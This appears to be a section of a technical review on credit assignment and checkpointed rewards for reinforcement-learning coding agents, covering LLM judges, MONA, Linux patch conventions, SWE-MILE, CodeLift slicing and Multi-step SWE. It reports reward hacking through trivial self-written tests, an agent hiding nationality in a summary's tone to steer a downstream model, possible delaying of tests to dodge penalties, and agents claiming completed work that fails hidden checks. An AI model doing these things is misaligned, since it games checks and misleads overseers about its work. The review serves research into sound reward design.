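Building the graph takes only about 0.04% of training time. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, success rose from 67.1% with outcome rewards to 87.0% with the graph. On ALFWorld, it rose from 77.9% to 92.7% for a small model. Cheng and colleagues did not test the method on code.

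Matching states is hard in code because two attempts rarely reach exactly the same state. One agent may name a parameter `currency` and another `currency_code`, or both may make the same edits after reading different files. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, reject state matching for this reason, noting that attempts often run to more than 100 turns and diverge. Cui and colleagues make the same objection. If no states match, Cheng and colleagues' method falls back on the outcome advantage.

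Cheng and colleagues added random advertisements to a simulated shopping site and treated two pages as the same if numerical summaries of their text were at least 95% similar. This approximate matching helped, and success stayed at about 78% even with the most advertisements. Approximate matching would be risky for code, where a working program and a broken one may differ by a single bracket.

### Judges that read the whole attempt

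A language model can also judge an attempt after it has ended, when it is clear whether a broken state led anywhere. In Han and colleagues' system, SWE-TRACE, one model writes a list of criteria for each task, such as which functions the agent should change and how many steps it should need. Another model then gives the finished attempt a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is:

- (1 − γ) × s if the final program fails its tests
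- γ + (1 − γ) × s if it passes

The number γ lies between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.8, failed attempts earn between 0 and 0.2 and successful ones between 0.8 and 1. An attempt that breaks the program and then repairs it always earns more than one that fails, even if the judge rates its route poorly. But every step in the attempt gets the same reward, so the judge's assessment does not help identify which edits were useful.

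Dong and colleagues' method, Gagar, compares attempts with one another. A grading agent opens all the attempts at a task, reads the patches, runs extra checks if necessary and ranks those that pass the tests. The ranking gives each passing attempt a weight f, and then:

new advantage = old advantage × f ÷ the average f of the passing attempts

Suppose three of eight attempts pass, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.625. If their weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.2, their new advantages are about 0.89, 0.80 and 0.18. Their total stays the same, and the failed attempts keep their old advantages.

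Gagar is relevant to the worry about shallow edits because the largest part of its grade, 30%, depends on whether the patch fixes the root cause or only works around a symptom. Another 20% depends on keeping the change small, and the grader marks down unrelated refactoring. A deep change should therefore score well if the task requires it and badly if it is optional. The grader ranks only finished patches that pass, so temporary breakage does not itself affect the grade, but a deep change that fails gets no benefit from the grading.

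After 28 training steps, a model trained with Gagar solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a collection of long programming tasks, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on test results alone. The second model had reached 58.5% before its performance began to decline, so the gap is partly due to more stable training with Gagar. The grader takes about ten minutes per group of attempts, though much of that time overlaps with other work.

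While the agent is still working, Han and colleagues reuse their judge to score several possible next actions and discard the weak ones. The judge then has only an unfinished attempt to go on, so it has to predict whether a breaking edit will lead to a good program.

### Approving an edit in advance

A judge who can predict well could approve the first edit of the currency change because it belongs to a sound plan. The reward would then depend on a forecast instead of a check that anyone can reproduce, such as compiling the code. The forecast may be wrong, and an agent may learn to influence it.

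Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose forecasts as a safety measure. Their method trains an agent to choose each action for its own reward only:

reward for an action = immediate reward + an overseer's approval

The overseer bases its approval of an action on how useful it expects the action to be later, without seeing the consequences. Because later rewards don't count toward the action, the agent has no incentive to set up a scheme that would raise its reward several steps later. Credit is purely local, but it comes from the overseer's prediction instead of a test score.

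One experiment in the MONA paper shows why the method cuts off later rewards. An agent first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. A language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expected the same output, and then wrote poor code that passed them. With MONA, the agent earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

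Crediting an edit for later success can reward a useful edit that temporarily breaks the code, but it can also reward an agent for weakening the tests. In both cases, an early action earns credit because a later one succeeds. The reward calculation alone can't distinguish the two, so someone has to understand what the early action was for.

Sampling continuations does not solve this problem. In another experiment, an agent summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and the decision whether to grant the loan came in a second step. The data made nationality useful for earning reward. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the agent's summary. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed copy responded to the hints. Like the fixed copy, a prover is a separate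 policy that continues from the agent's work, so a coding agent might learn to leave code or comments that steer the prover towards passing the tests by a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on real outcomes. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. In a less restrictive version, they predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Simulating continuations ranks lower, and replaying the real outcome is ordinary reinforcement learning. By that ranking, progress under a prover offers limited protection, and the rules used for Kevin and in *MURPHY* offer none.

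An agent trained on approval in advance will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Similarly, an overseer might reject a code edit that breaks 40 files if its benefit is hard to see. The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers, so developers have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first.

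A further risk in refactoring is that the agent earns approval for the first edit by presenting a convincing plan, and keeps that approval even if it never updates the last caller. Agents already tend to leave large refactorings unfinished. The overseer could record how often approved plans succeed and become stricter with agents that abandon them, but approval would then depend on outcomes again, which MONA is designed to avoid.

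## Checking at chosen points instead of after every edit

A developer who prefers not to rely on forecasts can keep the strict compiler and test checks but run them less often, ideally only when a change is complete. This allows the code to break temporarily between checks.

### What fewer checks miss

Suppose a check passes if the program compiles and still passes every test it passed at the start. In the currency example, a developer could run this check after every edit, every second edit or every fifth, and always on the final program. A developer who checks less often will test fewer of the direct route's four broken states, but may find it harder to locate a real mistake.

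Suppose the agent makes such a mistake in its third edit, which updates the second caller. It enters a currency code that does not exist, so the program is still well-formed but one page crashes. The table shows how many edits could contain the mistake, based only on which checks passed.

| Check after every | Broken states seen on the direct route, without the mistake | Suspect edits, direct route | Suspect edits, default-value route |
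|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 edits | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 edits | 0 | 5 | 5 |

On the default-value route, every intermediate version should work, so a failed check narrows the search to the edits since the last successful one. On the direct route, checks fail from the first edit onwards with or without the mistake, so checking more often adds penalties without helping to locate it.

How checking less often affects the reward depends on the formula. With the same test scores as before, checking after every second edit leaves the direct route's total at −0.80 if losses count double, but raises it from −3.50 to −1.70 under the best-so-far rule. If the only check comes after the fifth edit, both rules give +0.10.

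But checks at a fixed interval can easily land in the middle of a change. If the agent first corrects a typo elsewhere, its fifth edit is only the fourth of the currency change, and the program is still broken when it is checked. With a check after every fifth edit, four of the five possible starting points cause this problem. The placement of checks therefore matters as much as their number. A single check at the end never penalises temporary breakage, but it is an outcome reward and doesn't show which edits helped.

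### The rule for Linux patches

Linux kernel developers submit large changes as a series of patches, one for each logical change, and check the kernel after each patch. *Posting patches*, in the kernel documentation, requires the kernel to build and run properly after each one, so that it still works if someone applies only part of the series.

The rule applies only to the patches developers submit, so their working copies can break as often as necessary. The guide tells them to look at their changes in final form and then split them up, because reviewers want self-contained changes, "not the path you took to get to those changes".

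The rule exists mainly to support git bisect, a tool that finds the patch that introduced a fault. Gentoo Wiki's *Kernel git-bisect* gives an example with eight patches. The user builds a kernel with the first four, checks whether the fault appears, then repeats this with whichever half contains it. Three builds are enough to find the patch, provided each kernel compiles and runs. People don't normally search an agent's individual edits this way, so this argument for working code applies to what the agent submits, not to every edit before it.

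*Submitting patches*, also in the kernel documentation, says to put a single change to many files in one patch, which would keep the price function and its four callers together. *Posting patches* warns against splitting changes too finely, as one developer did by sending edits to a single file as 500 patches. It also advises against adding a large body of code that stays unused until the last patch switches it on. If that code has a bug, the search identifies the last patch, although the mistake is in an earlier one. A reward for each checkpoint can misplace blame in the same way, because a mistake doesn't lower the reward until a test exposes it.

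### Checkpoints set by the tool

An editing tool can make a whole change count as one edit. The agents that Cui and colleagues trained with SWE-MILE can replace text in one file or apply a patch to several files at once, and either action counts as one step. By SWE-MILE's formula, the first edit on the direct route gets −0.078, but a single patch that updates the function and all four callers gets +0.20, even though both approaches produce the same finished code.

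To write that patch, the agent must find every caller before it changes the function. It can't use the compiler's errors as a list of callers it still has to update, and if the patch fails, the mistake could be in any of five places. The developer also has no control over how much the agent puts into a patch. If the agent puts all its changes into one patch, a check after every edit runs only once, at the end.

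This already happens on small repairs. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 200 SWE-bench tasks and found that the agents finished 54–66% of cases with a single edit.

### Checkpoints set by the trainer

The training system can instead group edits after the agent has made them. SWE-MILE does this when an agent builds a whole project, where each test run takes about five minutes. If consecutive edits change the same set of files, the system tests the code only after the last edit and divides the net change in test results equally among the edits.

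In the earlier example, an edit that breaks 20 tests gets −0.6 and the edit that restores them gets +0.3. If both edits change the same file, SWE-MILE scores them together and each gets zero. This removes the penalty for temporary breakage and the imbalance that the caps create.

Cui and colleagues introduced merging to save time, and it saved about three test runs per attempt, roughly a tenth of the total. The rule works better for small changes than for large ones. If the price function and its callers are in five different files, no two consecutive edits change the same files, so SWE-MILE would test all four broken states. It would merge the five edits if all the code were in one file.

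Dividing credit equally also hides differences between edits in a group. If one edit repairs six tests and the next adds a useless comment to the same file, both get the same credit.

### Checkpoints set by the agent

CodeLift leaves the choice to the agent. Xu and colleagues reason that an agent usually runs tests when it wants to know whether its changes work, so the program at that point could be a candidate for submission. Their method, called snapshot slicing, works like this:

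1. Whenever the agent runs a recognised test command, save a copy of its changes.
2. Run the hidden tests on each copy, ignoring the results of the agent's own tests.
3. Divide the attempt into slices that end where the hidden test results changed, with the last slice ending at the final program.
4. Give every action in a slice the same advantage.

Each copy gets a score between 0 and 1 by the same rule as the final program. The advantage is:

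slice advantage = (score at the end of the slice − final score) + (final score − average final score of the other attempts)

The final score cancels out, so a slice's advantage is simply its own end score minus the other attempts' average. In one worked example, that average is 0.25:

| End of slice | Score | Advantage with slicing | Advantage without slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test run | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
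| Second test run | 0.8 | +0.55 | +0.45 |
| Final program | 0.7 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

The last slice lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.7 but still gets +0.45, because the method compares each slice with other attempts, not with the slice before it. An agent can therefore make a good program somewhat worse and still receive positive credit.

Slicing keeps later mistakes from counting against earlier useful work. In one attempt on NumPy, a numerical library for Python, the agent made a repair that passed all eight tests, then rewrote it and broke five of them. Slicing gives the repair +0.14 and only the rewrite −0.52, whereas without slicing every action would get −0.52.

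But a slice that ends in a broken state is still marked down, even if the agent goes on to succeed. In an attempt on aiohttp, a library for web communication, the agent added a necessary check but forgot to import a name the check used. It ran the tests, added the import and finished with a correct program. The first slice gets an advantage of −0.86 and the second gets +0.14. The negative advantage applies to everything in the first slice, including the check that stayed in the final program. The formula would treat a deliberate break the same way as this accidental one.

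An unfinished program can lose credit even when nothing in it is broken, because the method compares it with finished programs from other attempts. In the CodeLift training run, slicing changed the advantage from positive to negative in 23.9% of intermediate slices, and from zero or negative to positive in 23.4%. The 23.9% includes both broken programs and programs that were only incomplete.

To measure the benefit of slicing, Xu and colleagues trained the model without it. They also added slicing to a simpler reward, the harmonic mean of the two pass rates.

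| Scoring rule | SWE-bench Verified, without and with slicing | SWE-bench Pro (Python), without and with slicing |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLift | 35.83%, 38.30% | 19.88%, 20.16% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45%, 35.55% | 16.92%, 19.36% |

Slicing did better in all four comparisons. With CodeLift's own scores, it helped much less on SWE-bench Pro, where changes more often involve several files and temporary breakage should matter more, but with the harmonic mean it helped more there. Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain part of this pattern. Slicing adds fairly little work, since it requires testing an average of 2.35 extra versions per attempt and no additional attempts.

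### An incentive to put off testing

An agent that chooses its own checkpoints can avoid a penalty by not testing while the program is broken. Suppose two attempts take the direct route in the currency example, and the other attempts at the task average 0.5. One agent runs the tests after its first edit to find the outdated calls, then again at the end. The other runs them only at the end. If the broken program scores zero, slicing gives:

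| When the agent tests | First edit | Other four edits |
|---|---|---|
| After edits 1 and 5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| After edit 5 only | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The code is identical, but the agent loses credit for looking at the errors early. Training could therefore teach it to make the whole change before testing, which is harmless here, or to postpone tests that would have caught a mistake. The incentive can also encourage earlier testing, because testing a good intermediate version secures credit for it even if a later edit breaks the program.

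A reward can also directly discourage testing. Xu and colleagues adapted an earlier method, VeRPO, for comparison. In the adapted method, the reward for final success shrinks by 5% for every version scored, including the final one. A successful attempt receives 0.90 for its success if it includes one test run and 0.60 if it includes nine. The method also gives credit for each version, so the net effect on testing is unclear.

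Agents in the CodeLift runs may have delayed testing. Over the same number of training batches, Xu and colleagues counted 1,047 intermediate slices in the run with slicing and 5,741 in the run without it. The 2.35 extra versions per attempt show that the agents were still testing. They may have broken less code, written more of each change before testing, or learned to test at safer moments. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also report that test results fell less often between scored points late in training, but an agent that tested only at safe moments would produce the same result.

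Agents already vary greatly in how often and when they test. In 7,745 public attempts at SWE-bench tasks, Lin and colleagues found that agents averaged from 2.0 to 18.7 test runs per task, depending on the model and the software around it. GPT-5.2 with a minimal set of tools made 76.3% of its test runs in the last third of the attempt, compared with about 30% for GPT-4 with SWE-agent. Slicing would give the GPT-5.2 agent very few checkpoints. These differences do not show that any reward caused the late testing.

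On small repairs, an outcome reward may do little to stop an agent from putting off testing to avoid penalties. When Lin and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex not to run tests and left out the software that the tests needed, the agents solved only 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks on average, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that put off testing would therefore lose little on such tasks, but it might lose much more on a large refactoring, which the experiment did not cover.

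Evidence from other training runs is mixed and mostly indirect:

- In *CodeMidas* (2026), the number of different commands that a coding agent used to check its edits rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per attempt during training.
- *SWE-Master* (2026) describes agents trained with a pass/fail reward that kept checking for too long. About 24% of the attempts that ran out of room before submitting had already solved the task.
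- In *FaithEyes* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a model almost stopped using its tools when it earned the tool reward only for correct answers.
- *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool calls early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

These results show that training can change how often a model uses an optional tool, in either direction. They don't show whether penalties at self-chosen checkpoints make coding agents delay their tests. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without slicing and recording when it runs tests, how many edits it makes between them, and how often it submits a fault that an earlier test would have caught.

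### Checkpoints set by the task

An agent can't avoid checks by testing less if the task sets when they run. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues divide each task into complete requests, such as updating a Lua interpreter from Lua 5.3 to 5.4. The agent has two to four hours for each request and can break the program any number of times while it works. Hidden checks run only after it stops, and most of them also test behaviour from earlier requests.

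*Multi-step SWE* is a benchmark, but a developer could use it for training by giving a reward at each checkpoint. An average task would then provide about eight rewards instead of one, without penalising code that is broken between checkpoints. Someone has to choose checkpoints where it is reasonable to expect a working program. Zeng and colleagues base theirs on real releases, standards and stages of migration. A typical SWE-bench task contains only one request, so this method would provide only the outcome reward.

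Checkpoints this far apart locate faults only roughly. Agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each request after the first, and a failed check does not show which edit in that time was wrong. One fault can also lose the agent several rewards, because the agent keeps building on its own code. Agents passed 70.2% of requests that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure, although some of that gap comes from harder tasks and weaker models.

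Between checkpoints, agents have to find their own mistakes, and they often miss them. When an agent reported a request as complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the work failed the hidden checks 57% of the time. Many agents had tested the program only against their own reading of the requirements. In the successful attempts that Zeng and colleagues describe, agents more often used an independent standard, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program.
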